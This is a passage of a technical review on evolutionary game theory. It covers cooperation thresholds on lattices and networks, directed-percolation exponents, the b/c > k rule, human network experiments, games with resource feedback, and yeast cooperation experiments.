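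Defectors can die out even when b is above 1. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4b, more than anyone near it, so a neighbour soon copies it. Each of the two defectors then has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b, while the cooperators beside them earn 4. If b is below 4/3, one of the two soon switches back. If the original defector switches, the lone defector has in effect moved by one site. Small groups of defectors therefore wander over the lattice, merge when they collide, and sometimes disappear when the last defector mistakenly copies a lower-earning cooperator. If groups disappear faster than they split, cooperation takes over the whole lattice.

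The numbers depend heavily on details of the model. Letting players also play against themselves gives every cooperator an extra point, which favours cooperation. With eight neighbours instead of four, cooperators vanish before b reaches 1.4 at every noise level that Szabó and Tőke tried. *Game theory and physics* (Hauert and Szabó, 2005) drops self-play and makes cooperators bear a cost even when their partner defects. At K = 0.1, cooperators then survive only if the benefit to the partner is at least 48 times the cost.

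In the public goods game on a lattice, cooperators and defectors also coexist over a range of multipliers. Hauert (2005), in *Public goods games*, simulated groups of five and found that cooperators survive from a multiplier of about 3 and defectors disappear at about 3.65. In a mixed population, the threshold for groups of this size is 5.

### Absorbing states and directed percolation

Players in these models change strategy only by copying other players, so a strategy that has vanished cannot return. Universal cooperation and universal defection are therefore *absorbing states*, which the system can enter but never leave. Each threshold separates one of these states from an *active* state, in which both strategies persist and the pattern keeps changing.

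Physicists know this kind of transition from *directed percolation*, a model of water trickling down through porous rock in which each channel is open with a certain probability. If too few channels are open, every trickle eventually stops, and if enough are open, some water can run on forever. If depth is read as time, the same model describes an epidemic in which each infected site either infects its neighbours or recovers. Cooperators behave in the same way near the upper threshold. They live in small colonies that drift, split, merge and sometimes vanish, and a colony can arise only from another colony.

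Peter Grassberger and Hans-Karl Janssen conjectured that all models with one such spreading quantity and a single absorbing state share the same exponents, unless they have special symmetries. The share vanishes with an exponent of about 0.58 in two dimensions and 1 in four or more. Changing the noise or the copying rule moves the threshold but not the exponent, so the exponent identifies the type of transition. Szabó and Tőke's three exponents agree with 0.58 within their errors, as does the 0.57 ± 0.03 that Hauert and Szabó measured. An exponent of 1 would have meant that local clustering no longer mattered near the threshold.

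At K = 0.1, Szabó and Tőke found no power law where defectors vanish. They attributed this to the low noise, at which the rates of splitting and disappearing change very unevenly with b. The power law did appear at K = 0.5. Hauert adds that the evidence for directed percolation also includes matching exponents for the size of fluctuations and the distance over which players' strategies are correlated.

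With an exponent of 0.56, moving ten times closer to the threshold divides the share of cooperators by only 3.6, so cooperation appears common until shortly before it collapses.

### Measuring a threshold by simulation

These results come from *Monte Carlo* simulation, which uses random numbers to play out the model. One Monte Carlo step is as many random picks as there are players, so players get one chance each, on average, to revise their strategy. The program discards the early steps, when the share of cooperators is still drifting, and averages over later ones. Hauert and Szabó averaged over 10,000 steps far from the threshold and up to a million close to it.

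Simulations must run longer near the threshold because the population settles more slowly as the threshold approaches. Lattices must also be larger because fluctuations grow, as does the *correlation length*, the distance over which strategies are related. A small lattice can lose its last colony of cooperators by chance when a large one would keep some. As a rule of thumb, Hauert recommends a lattice large enough that the typical fluctuation in a strategy's share is much smaller than the share itself.

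To find the exponent, researchers plot the logarithm of the share against the logarithm of the distance from the threshold. The points form a straight line, with the exponent as its slope, only if the assumed threshold is right. An error of 0.001 in the threshold hardly matters at a distance of 0.1 but badly distorts the points at a distance of 0.001, so researchers have to estimate the threshold and the exponent together.

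*Finite-size scaling* makes use of small lattices instead of avoiding them. Near the threshold the correlation length is the only length that matters, so the share of cooperators c on a lattice L sites wide depends on the ratio of L to the correlation length:

c = L^(−β/ν) f((b* − b) L^(1/ν)).

Here b* is the threshold, β is the exponent of the share, ν is the exponent of the correlation length, and f is the same function for every lattice size. At the threshold the argument of f is zero, so c is proportional to L^(−β/ν). For directed percolation in two dimensions β/ν is about 0.8, so each doubling of L reduces the share in the surviving runs to 57% of its previous value. Multiplying the measured shares by L^0.8 and plotting them against b gives one curve for each lattice size, and the curves cross at the threshold. If the curves do not cross at a single point, the transition is probably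 of another type.

Saif and Gade needed a test for a jump, because their population often kept its cooperators for a very long time before suddenly losing them all. They used the *Binder cumulant*,

U = 1 − ⟨c⁴⟩ / (3⟨c²⟩²),

where the angle brackets denote averages. If the share stays close to one value, U is 2/3. If the lattice has no cooperators half of the time and a fixed share of them the other half, U falls to 1/3. A dip in U therefore points to two alternating states and a discontinuous transition, and Saif and Gade found such a dip as they varied p. Hauert had written in 2005 that nobody had yet found a jump in a spatial game. Saif and Gade's plots of the jump come from lattices only 60 and 100 sites wide, much smaller than those in the studies of continuous transitions, so the dip is important evidence.

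### Approximating the neighbourhood

Simulations give numerical results but no formula. The simplest formula comes from the *mean-field* approximation, which treats the lattice as a well-mixed population and so leads back to the replicator equation.

*Pair approximation* keeps track of how often each combination of strategies occurs on neighbouring sites. It assumes that a player's neighbours are related to each other only through that player, so that

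P(CDC) ≈ P(CD) P(DC) / P(D),

where P(CDC) is the probability that three players in a row cooperate, defect and cooperate. This closes the equations, since every larger pattern reduces to pairs. Larger clusters give better results. Szabó and Tőke used clusters of up to six sites, which requires solving for 20 unknowns, and the approximations with four or more sites agreed well with their simulations inside the range of coexistence.

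All of these approximations fail near the thresholds. With four or six sites they predicted that the share of cooperators would fall linearly to zero, and with five they predicted a jump, but the simulations showed a power law. The approximations fail because distant colonies are correlated near the thresholds, and a formula for a handful of sites leaves that out. Hauert and Szabó's pair approximation puts the minimum ratio of benefit to cost at about 4.4, compared with 48 in the simulation.

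Pair approximation also leaves out every feature of the network except the number of neighbours, so it gives the same answer for a square lattice and for a *random regular graph*, in which everyone has four neighbours drawn at random from the whole population. In simulations, cooperators do better on the random graph, and their share falls linearly to zero. Hauert and Szabó found a linear decline after replacing only 3% of a lattice's links with long-range ones. The exponent of 0.58 is therefore specific to populations spread over a surface, and social networks with many shortcuts should behave more like the random graph.

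### Benefit, cost and the number of neighbours

Pair approximation did yield a simple rule. In Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, each player has k neighbours, and a cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour to receive a benefit b. (From here on, b is the benefit and no longer the temptation.) At each step a random player dies, and the neighbours compete to fill the empty site, with chances in proportion to their success. Selection favours cooperation if

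b/c > k.

The derivation compares a cooperator and a defector next to the empty site. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Under pair approximation, the cooperator has, on average, exactly one more cooperator among them than the defector has. The cooperator thus gains an extra b but loses ck, so its advantage is b − ck. With four neighbours and a cost of 1, the advantage is 1 if the benefit is 5, and −1 if the benefit is 3.

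Selection "favours" cooperation here if a single cooperator has a better than 1/N chance of eventually taking over a population of N, and a single defector has a worse one. In a population of 100, a single cooperator's chance might be only slightly above 1%. The rule therefore marks the point where selection changes direction, without any jump in the share of cooperators. It assumes that the game has only a small effect on success and that the population is much larger than k. Ohtsuki and colleagues' simulations of 100 and 500 players suggest that b/c > k is necessary but not quite sufficient, and that the gap shrinks as the population grows.

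The way strategies spread matters even more. If players compare themselves with their neighbours and may keep their own strategy, selection favours cooperation only when b/c exceeds k + 2. If a successful player instead reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, because the competing cooperator and defector are neighbours. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, so both receive the same benefits and only the cooperator pays the cost. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) proved that selection never favours cooperation under this rule for any starting arrangement on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

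Hauert and Szabó's players also compare themselves with a neighbour, which helps to explain why the benefit had to be 48 times the cost on a lattice with k = 4. The other difference is that payoffs have a strong effect in their simulation, while the rule b/c > k assumes a weak one. To apply the rule to a real population, a researcher must therefore find out how its members replace or imitate each other.

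*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extends the rule to networks with strong and weak ties by replacing k with an *effective degree*, the effective number of neighbours per person. Someone with hundreds of acquaintances but a few close contacts may have a small effective degree, which would make cooperation easier to sustain than a simple count of neighbours suggests.

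### What people do on networks

Ohtsuki and colleagues suggested testing whether people with fewer neighbours cooperate more. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) arranged participants on a ring, each with 2, 4 or 6 neighbours. In each round, participants chose whether to pay 10 points per neighbour to give every neighbour b points, then saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

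In the first experiment, 109 students played 50 rounds with two neighbours and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed and declined when the experimenters reshuffled them before every round. The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online for 15 rounds and tested three values of k, the number of neighbours, each with a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation levelled off in the three combinations where b/c was greater than k and kept falling in the other six. In the final round, cooperation was no higher where b/c equalled k than where it was below k, as the rule predicts.

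With two neighbours, the change to sustained cooperation came between a b/c ratio of 2 and 4, and with four neighbours it came between 4 and 6. A high ratio alone does not explain this, because people with six neighbours did not sustain cooperation at b/c = 6. The evidence for the exact rule is weaker. When Rand and colleagues controlled for the ratio itself, the difference in final cooperation was only just significant (P = 0.047).

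Earlier experiments had found no benefit from networks, but Rand and colleagues point out that most of them had b/c below k. The largest exception is *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012). Rand and colleagues calculate that its payoffs correspond to a b/c of 5.67, and its players had 4 neighbours on a lattice or an average of 3.13 on an irregular network. According to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which reanalysed the data, 625 people played on the lattice, and cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both networks.

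The rule predicts that both networks should favour cooperation, so their similar results are not by themselves evidence against it. The decline in cooperation is harder to reconcile with the rule. Rand and colleagues object that the experiment had only one run on each network, and so only two independent observations, and that its high-school participants may have experimented more. Experimentation breaks up clusters of cooperators. In Rand and colleagues' own successful conditions, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time. At that rate, cooperation should in theory need a benefit-to-cost ratio above 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four.

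Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues explain their result differently. Their participants responded to what their neighbours did, not to how much those neighbours earned. They were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) put this behaviour into a model, along with some players who always cooperate or always defect, and obtained the same level of cooperation on every network as in a well-mixed population.

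If people don't copy successful neighbours, the derivation of b/c > k doesn't apply to them, and the rule's success in Rand and colleagues' experiment needs another explanation. Rand and colleagues suggest that a cooperator pays ck and receives b from each cooperating neighbour, so when b exceeds ck, one cooperating neighbour covers the cost. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would then follow the same rule without imitating anyone. Repeating the 2012 experiment many times on small lattices, with b/c above and below 4, would show whether the rule or the students caused the decline.

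### Games with three players

So far, cooperators have vanished gradually as the payoffs changed, except for the steps in Nowak and May's lattice. Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023), in *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, found a jump when some of the interactions involve three players. Their network is a *hypergraph*, in which a link may join more than two people. A fraction δ of the games have three players and the rest have two. In a three-player game, a player with one cooperating and one defecting partner earns a/2 more by cooperating than by defecting. If both partners make the same choice, the advantages are the same as in the two-player game, B if both defect and C if both cooperate.

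For a mixed population, the average advantage of cooperating simplifies to

(1 − x)B + xC + δx(1 − x)(a − B − C).

This is Helbing and Lozano's group-pressure game, with δ(a − B − C) in place of 2K. Cooperation therefore appears in a fold, at

δ = (√|B| + √|C|)² / (a − B − C).

For T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and a = 5, B and C both equal −0.5, and the threshold is δ = 1/3. If fewer than a third of the games have three players, everyone defects. At exactly a third, a state with 50% cooperators appears, and at δ = 0.5 the population settles at 79% cooperators if it starts with more than 21%. Universal defection is always stable. Simulations of 1,000 players on random hypergraphs matched these predictions. With an average of 20 games per player, the population was close to well mixed, so clusters contribute little to the jump.

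The result also depends less on group size than the title suggests. If a equals B + C, the last term vanishes and δ has no effect. With these two-player payoffs, a must exceed 1 for any share of three-player games to sustain cooperation. When a = 5, a player gains 2.5 by cooperating if exactly one of the two partners does, although full cooperation gives each player only 1. The result depends on the second cooperator in a group of three greatly increasing its own payoff by cooperating, as a pivotal contributor does in the collective-risk dilemma.

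*Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Chen, Wu and Guan, 2025) mainly studies payoffs that change with past play, but it also includes simulations with fixed payoffs that provide a check on the formula. These use B = C = −0.1 on networks of 5,000 players. The formula gives a threshold of 2/3 for a = 0.4 and 1 for a = 0.2. In the simulations, cooperation survived at high δ for a = 0.4 but hardly at all for a = 0.2.

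### Neighbours who decide together

Players in all these models revise their strategies alone, but *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma* (Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty, 2026) lets neighbours on a ring revise jointly. A cooperator gives each of its two neighbours a benefit b and lowers its own payoff by c per neighbour. At each step, a random player acts alone with probability 1 − p and defects, because defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever its neighbours do. With probability p, the player teams up with one neighbour, and the two change their strategies together if neither loses and at least one gains.

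Joint revision by a pair creates cooperation when b exceeds 2c and destroys it when b is below 2c. If two defectors switch to cooperation together, each loses 2c and gains b from the other, while what the outside neighbours give them stays the same. If two cooperators switch to defection together, each saves 2c and loses b.

For b above 2c, the share x of cooperators changes at the rate

dx/dt = 2p P(DD) − (1 − p)x.

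The first term counts pairs of defectors who switch together, and the second counts cooperators who defect when they revise alone. Pair approximation supplies P(DD), the probability that two neighbours both defect, and gives these stable shares:

| Probability p of joint revision | Cooperators, b below 2c | Cooperators, b above 2c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 73% |

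The share of cooperators doesn't depend on how far b exceeds 2c, so it jumps as b passes that threshold. If p rises from zero at a fixed b above 2c, the share grows smoothly and is about 2p while p is small. Simulations of 100 players agreed closely with these values. Assuming that neighbours' strategies are independent would instead give 79% at p = 0.9, because it ignores that cooperators arise in pairs.

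Cooperators can appear here even when everyone defects, because two defectors can agree to cooperate. Universal defection is therefore no longer absorbing when b exceeds 2c, and the slow extinction of cooperator colonies that produces directed percolation does not occur. For p strictly between 0 and 1, each side of the threshold has a single stable state, so there is no hysteresis. In the three-player game, by contrast, cooperation needs an initial critical mass of cooperators.

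On other networks, two neighbouring defectors gain by switching together if the benefit b exceeds the cost c times the number of neighbours of whichever player has more. Larger teams need a smaller benefit. On a square lattice, a pair needs a benefit of more than four times the cost, but in a block of four, each player has two partners inside the block, so a benefit of more than twice the cost is enough.

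Das Bairagya and colleagues assume that teaming up is free and that partners keep their agreements. They expect a cost of collaboration to shrink the range in which cooperation survives. On a ring, their threshold coincides with b/c > k, but copying and joint revision should give different results when players experiment. At the 5.1% experimentation rate that Rand and colleagues observed, copying sustains cooperation between two neighbours only above a b/c ratio of 3.35, while joint revision still creates it above 2. A ring experiment at a ratio of 3, with binding agreements between neighbours allowed in only some groups, would test this difference.

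## Games that change the resource they are played over

When herders overgraze a pasture, they change how much they gain next season from grazing heavily rather than holding back. A population with only two strategies can cycle only if a second quantity also changes, and here that quantity is the resource. Collective-risk models have a similar feedback loop when the danger depends on past success.

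### Cooperators restore, defectors deplete

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, describe the resource by a number n between 0 (depleted) and 1 (full). If x is the share of cooperators, the two quantities follow

ε dx/dt = x(1 − x) [(1 − x)B(n) + xC(n)]

dn/dt = n(1 − n) [θx − (1 − x)].

The first line is the replicator equation with payoffs that depend on n. In the second, each cooperator restores the resource θ times as fast as each defector depletes it. A small ε means that behaviour changes quickly compared with the resource. The payoff differences shift in proportion to n:

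B(n) = (1 − n)B₀ + nB₁ and C(n) = (1 − n)C₀ + nC₁,

where 0 marks the depleted state and 1 the full one. In the main case, B₀ and C₀ are positive, so cooperation pays when the resource is depleted. B₁ and C₁ are negative, so a full resource produces a prisoner's dilemma.

When the resource is low, cooperators spread and restore it. Defectors then spread and deplete it again. Whether this cycle settles depends on the payoffs at intermediate levels of the resource.

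### Deriving the threshold

The resource stays constant when θx = 1 − x, so the interior rest point has x = 1/(1 + θ). Cooperators and defectors earn the same there if θB(n) + C(n) = 0, which gives

n = (θB₀ + C₀) / (θB₀ + C₀ − θB₁ − C₁).

The share of cooperators at this point depends only on θ. A higher payoff for cooperators in the depleted state therefore raises the resource level without changing their long-run share.

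Since θB(n) + C(n) = 0, B and C have opposite signs at the rest point, and the game played there is either a snowdrift or a stag hunt. An extra cooperator changes the advantage of cooperating by C(n) − B(n), which equals −(1 + θ)B(n). In a snowdrift game this is negative and pushes the population back. In a stag hunt it is positive and pushes the population further away. The resource adds no push of its own, because its growth rate θx − (1 − x) does not contain n. The sum of the two eigenvalues is therefore

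x(1 − x)[C(n) − B(n)]/ε.

Their product is positive, since cooperators raise the resource and a higher resource lowers the advantage of cooperating. Two eigenvalues with a positive product have negative real parts exactly when their sum is negative, so the rest point is stable if B(n) is positive. Inserting the value of n cancels θ and leaves the condition

(R₀ − T₀)(P₁ − S₁) < (T₁ − R₁)(S₀ − P₀).

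Two of the payoff sets that Weitz and colleagues use, both with θ = 2, fall on opposite sides of it:

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted state: R, S, T, P | 3.5, 1, 2, 0.75 | 3.5, 1, 2, 0.05 |
| Full state: R, S, T, P | 4, 1, 4.5, 1.25 | 4, 1, 7, 2 |
| (R₀ − T₀)(P₁ − S₁) | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| (T₁ − R₁)(S₀ − P₀) | 0.125 | 2.85 |
| Rest point | 33% cooperators, resource at 67% | 33% cooperators, resource at 40% |
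| Game at the rest point | Stag hunt | Snowdrift |
| Long-run outcome | Ever wider swings | Rest |

In the first example, as in the fear dilemma with a fine, the stag hunt creates hysteresis. If the resource changes slowly, cooperators persist until it rises above 75%, and defectors then persist until it falls below 50%. In the second example, the game is a snowdrift when the resource is between 33% and 49%, so cooperation declines gradually as the resource recovers.

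Lowering P₀ in the first example from 0.75 to 0.25 makes the two products equal. The bracket in the replicator equation then splits into a factor in x and a factor in n, which gives a conserved quantity and closed orbits, as in the optional public goods game. Below 0.25, the population settles. Above 0.25, every path spirals out towards the edges and passes close to four corners in turn: full resource with defectors, depleted with defectors, depleted with cooperators, and full with cooperators. As P₀ rises past 0.25, the model therefore goes from a steady state to the widest possible oscillations, with no isolated cycle in between.

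Each lap near the edges takes longer than the last, as in rock-paper-scissors when losses exceed wins. The factor by which the laps lengthen approaches the ratio of the two products, 3 in the first example. If the last cooperators die out by chance on one of these laps, nothing in the equations restores the resource.

### What the depleted state must offer

Weitz and colleagues also let the depleted state be any of the four games, while keeping a prisoner's dilemma in the full state. If a lone cooperator in the depleted state earns less than the defectors around it, the population ends with universal defection and no resource. This happens even when the depleted game is a stag hunt, in which full cooperation would be stable if the game did not change. Cooperators restore the resource, but defectors earn more than cooperators once it is full, so defection spreads and permanently depletes it.

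If the depleted game is a snowdrift, cooperators always survive, but there may be too few of them to restore the resource. In one example θ is 0.2, so recovery requires more than 83% cooperators. With S₀ = 4, the depleted game supports only 75%, and the resource stays at zero. With S₀ = 9, it would support 89%, so the resource recovers to about 21% as the share of cooperators falls back to 83%. The transition is continuous and occurs at S₀ = 6.

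### Why the speed of the resource drops out

The threshold does not depend on ε, because ε rescales the sum of the eigenvalues without changing its sign. However, ε affects how fast the swings grow. In the first example, a small swing grows by a factor of about 4.4 per lap at ε = 0.1, 1.6 at ε = 1 and 1.15 at ε = 10. A policy that only slows the depletion and recovery of such a resource would delay ruin but not prevent it.

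This result depends on the resource changing only through what people do. In *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) also let the resource change by itself. Their example is a fishery, where the stock affects the relative reward of heavy and light fishing, and the fishing affects the stock. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) lists renewable and decaying resources among the cases this extension covers.

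When the resource decays, its rate of change can determine whether the population settles. In a simple model, the resource n drifts towards the current share of cooperators x at rate δ, so that dn/dt = δ(x − n), and the payoffs are those of the first example with ε = 1. The rest point is now at x = n = 0.73, where the sum of the eigenvalues is x(1 − x)[C(n) − B(n)] − δ, or 0.031 − δ. If δ exceeds 0.031, the population settles, although the game at the rest point is still a stag hunt. If δ is smaller, the rest point is unstable. The edges also repel the population, because rare cooperators do better when the resource is depleted and rare defectors do better when it is full. The population therefore ends on a limit cycle between the rest point and the edges.

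Changing how people imitate each other can also produce limit cycles. The replicator equation describes people who imitate others at a rate proportional to the payoff difference. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) drops this proportionality and finds limit cycles.

Competition between neighbours changes the number of stable states. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations*, Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025) model a population in which each player has k neighbours and the offspring of successful players replace a random neighbour. The payoffs in the depleted state mirror those in the full state, so the cycles are closed orbits, as in a mixed population with the same payoffs. When T − R = −0.25 and P − S = 1 in the full state, and θ = 1.8, full cooperation with a full resource is stable if players have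 more than five neighbours, and closed orbits also exist. With three or four neighbours, only the closed orbits remain. Full cooperation is harder to sustain in smaller neighbourhoods because, under this replacement rule, cooperators help the players they compete with.

### Payoffs that follow the level of cooperation

If the decaying resource reacts very quickly, n equals x at all times, and the payoffs depend directly on the share of cooperators. Quetti, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation*, study this case, with social norms or reputations in mind. In one example, the game near universal defection has B = 0.4 and C = 0.75, which is harmony. As cooperation spreads, the game moves towards a prisoner's dilemma with B = C = −1. The population settles where

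0.4 − 1.05x − 0.35x² = 0,

at about 34% cooperators. The game at that point has B = −0.08 and C = 0.15, so by its label it is a stag hunt. With these payoffs fixed, 34% would be the unstable boundary between universal defection and universal cooperation. With feedback it is the only stable state. Quetti and colleagues call such cases *chimera games*.

The label fails because it describes how the advantage of cooperating changes with x when the payoffs are fixed. At 34% that slope is +0.23. Each additional cooperator also makes the payoffs less favourable to cooperation, which contributes −1.52, so the total slope is −1.29. If the payoffs become more favourable as cooperation spreads, for example by moving from a prisoner's dilemma towards a harmony game, interior rest points are unstable and the starting state determines which extreme the population reaches.

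A delay can turn the stable mixture into a cycle. If payoffs reflect the level of cooperation some time ago, people keep cooperating under incentives from a time of scarcity, and the population overshoots. In the example, a Hopf bifurcation occurs at a delay of about 4.2 units of time, and the cycles last about 19 units at the onset. The delay does not move the rest point, so a survey of average cooperation could easily miss the change.

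The outcome also depends on how payoffs respond to the fraction of cooperators, x. If they follow the square of x, and so change little until cooperation is common, some pairs of games gain two new rest points, one of them stable. A stag hunt that shifts towards a prisoner's dilemma leads to universal defection under a proportional response, but under the squared response it can also sustain a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

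### Checking a 2026 set of thresholds

Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, use the mirrored payoffs of Weitz and colleagues and set the state of the environment equal to x. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)[(1 − x)B + xC],

where B = S − P and C = R − T are the values at full cooperation. One half is always a rest point, because the two mirrored games then carry equal weight and cancel. Naming each case after the game at full cooperation gives outcomes very different from the usual ones:

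| Game at full cooperation | Outcome with fixed payoffs | Outcome with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Everyone defects | Half cooperate |
| Harmony | Everyone cooperates | All or none, with the boundary at one half |
| Snowdrift | A mixture | Universal defection, or a mixture with at least half cooperating |
| Stag hunt | All or none | Universal cooperation, or a mixture with at most half cooperating |

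Chen and colleagues raise the temptation T at R = 3 and S = 1 and find two thresholds, T = R and T = R + S − P. Full cooperation is stable exactly when R exceeds T, so it loses stability at T = 3 whatever the value of P, the payoff for mutual defection. Only the second threshold, where the mixture at one half becomes stable, depends on P, falling from 4 at P = 0 to 2 at P = 2. Chen and colleagues state that both thresholds depend on P and that a higher P delays the loss of stable cooperation, but neither claim follows from their equations.

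P affects how cooperation is lost. At P = 0, the share of cooperators falls gradually from 100% at T = 3 to 50% at T = 4. At P = 2, it drops from 100% to 50% as T passes 3. A high P also makes full cooperation harder to reach when T is below 3. At T = 2.5, the population must start with more than 67% cooperators if P = 2, compared with 50% if P = 0. However, universal defection is unstable whenever P exceeds S. In the mirrored game, P is what a cooperator earns against a defector when the environment is ruined, so "punishment" is a misleading name for it.

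Chen and colleagues also ran the model on a lattice with four neighbours per player. They report agreement with the theory, but in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4 and P = 2, about 35% of players cooperated, not half.

### When each pair has its own game

Everyone who shares a resource faces the same payoffs. Cooperators benefit more directly from the feedback if two people's past behaviour affects only the game between them. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019) models this on a network where everyone has k neighbours. A cooperator always loses c and gives its partner a benefit of b₁ in game 1 or b₂ in game 2, where b₁ > b₂. A pair plays game 1 next if both cooperated, and game 2 otherwise.

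Strategies change rarely enough for the pair's game to match its behaviour almost all the time. Two cooperators therefore earn b₁ − c each, while a defector who exploits a cooperator gets only b₂. The population evolves as if it played one fixed game with R = b₁ − c, S = −c, T = b₂ and P = 0. In a large network where neighbours compete to fill the site of a player who has died, selection favours cooperators over defectors if (k + 1)R + (k − 1)S exceeds (k − 1)T + (k + 1)P. Substituting the payoffs gives

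b₁/c > k − [(k − 1)/2] (b₁ − b₂)/c.

Without transitions, b₁ equals b₂ and the condition is the familiar b/c > k. With 100 neighbours, the critical ratio falls from 100 to 50.5 if b₁ exceeds b₂ by c. In a French high school where students had 36 contacts on average, the same difference would lower it from 36 to 18.5. The effect is large because a defector loses b₁ − b₂ with each cooperating neighbour and can have many such neighbours.

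If players instead compare themselves with a neighbour, the condition becomes b₁ − b₂ > 2c for any k, whereas without transitions selection never favours cooperation over defection under this rule. If mutual cooperation leads to the poorer game and exploitation to the richer one, the critical ratio for 100 neighbours rises to 150.5. The game that follows mutual defection makes no difference, because two defectors earn nothing in either game.

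Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, extend the calculation to irregular networks and other games, asking when a single cooperator has a better than 1/N chance of taking over. In the game above, transitions with b₁ − b₂ = c lower the critical ratio from 9.92 to 6.84 on a network with a few highly connected players. In the snowdrift game, transitions raise the critical ratio. A lone cooperator in that game shares in the benefit it produces, so a downgrade after one-sided cooperation reduces the cooperator's payoff as well as the defector's. If the criterion instead compares a single cooperator's chance of taking over with a single defector's, transitions have no effect on the snowdrift game in networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

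Their formula for a network in which all N players are connected needs a correction. It gives a critical ratio of

b₁/c = −(N − 1) + [(N + 1)/3] (b₁ − b₂)/c,

and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a minimum that transitions make positive, and so attainable, once b₁ − b₂ exceeds 3c. But without transitions the formula gives −(N − 1), which every positive ratio exceeds, although selection never favours cooperation in that case. The formula is therefore an upper limit. With 100 players and b₁ − b₂ = 4c, cooperation is favoured when b₁/c is below about 36. Higher benefits hurt because a cooperator gives them to all its rivals and never to itself.

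### Evidence outside the models

Evidence for feedback cycles in real populations is still indirect. Weitz and colleagues suggest vaccination, water use and microbes that release useful enzymes as candidates, but test none. Researchers have linked refusals to vaccinate in Northern California to outbreaks of childhood diseases, which change the incentive to vaccinate. This documents only part of one cycle, and showing that the cycle repeats would require a much longer record.

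*Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics of Bimatrix Games* (2022) gives the repeated waves of COVID-19 as an example of oscillations from environmental feedback. Waves alone are weak evidence for the game, because new variants, seasons and waning immunity can produce them even if nobody responds to incentives. The model also predicts the order of the peaks. The resource grows as long as the fraction of cooperators exceeds 1/(1 + θ), so it should peak after cooperation does, by about a quarter of a cycle when the swings are small. Records of both behaviour and the resource could test this.

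Experiments with microbes could test the threshold. An experimenter could hold the shared resource at a low and then a high level, and at each level measure how fast rare cooperators grow among defectors and how fast rare defectors grow among cooperators. These four measurements give B₀, C₀, B₁ and C₁, which predict whether the mixed culture will settle or oscillate. Repeating the experiment with a resource that changes more slowly would then show whether the resource also renews or decays by itself, since its speed should affect the outcome only if it does.

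## Thresholds measured in yeast and tumour cells

Most of the thresholds described so far follow from payoffs that a modeller or experimenter chose. For cells, the payoff is their growth rate, which researchers can measure. They can also change it with a different food or a drug, moving a culture across a threshold.

### Yeast that share their sugar

Baker's yeast prefers simple sugars such as glucose, but it can live on sucrose by making invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose near the cell wall. About 1% of the resulting sugar stays with the cell that produced it, and the rest drifts away to other cells (*Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, 2013). In 2009, Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden mixed producers with a strain that avoids the metabolic burden of making invertase. In most cases the two strains came to coexist, as in a snowdrift game.

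They varied the cost by using a producer strain that could not make the amino acid histidine, so that less histidine in the medium slowed only the producers. They varied the benefit by adding glucose. The producers' share fell as either the cost or the added glucose rose, and the producers died out when both were high enough.

A simple version of their model explains the coexistence. Measure glucose in units of what a culture of producers alone would release, and let G be the amount available to everyone. A producer has G + 0.01, because it keeps 1% of its own output. If growth were proportional to glucose, producers would gain 0.01 − c, where c is the cost, whatever the mixture. The culture would jump from all producers to none at c = 0.01. In fact, growth rises steeply while glucose is scarce and then levels off, roughly as the 0.15th power of glucose. The producers' advantage is therefore

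(G + 0.01)^0.15 − G^0.15 − c.

With no other producers and no added glucose, G is zero and a producer's advantage is 0.50 − c. In a culture of producers, the advantage is 0.0015 − c. Both strains therefore survive at any cost c between 0.0015 and 0.50.

At c = 0.01, the strains grow equally fast when G is about 0.10, the level that a culture with 10% producers supplies. Added glucose replaces an equal amount from producers, so their share falls linearly, with a continuous transition to zero when the added glucose alone reaches 0.10.

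### When population size changes too

That calculation leaves out the density of the culture. In a sparse culture, even a high share of producers releases too little glucose for fast growth. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, tracked both density and the share of producers in yeast cultures that they diluted 667-fold into fresh medium every day. A culture that grows less than 667-fold in a day shrinks. Cultures of producers alone either collapsed or settled at about 59,600 cells per microlitre, depending on their starting density.

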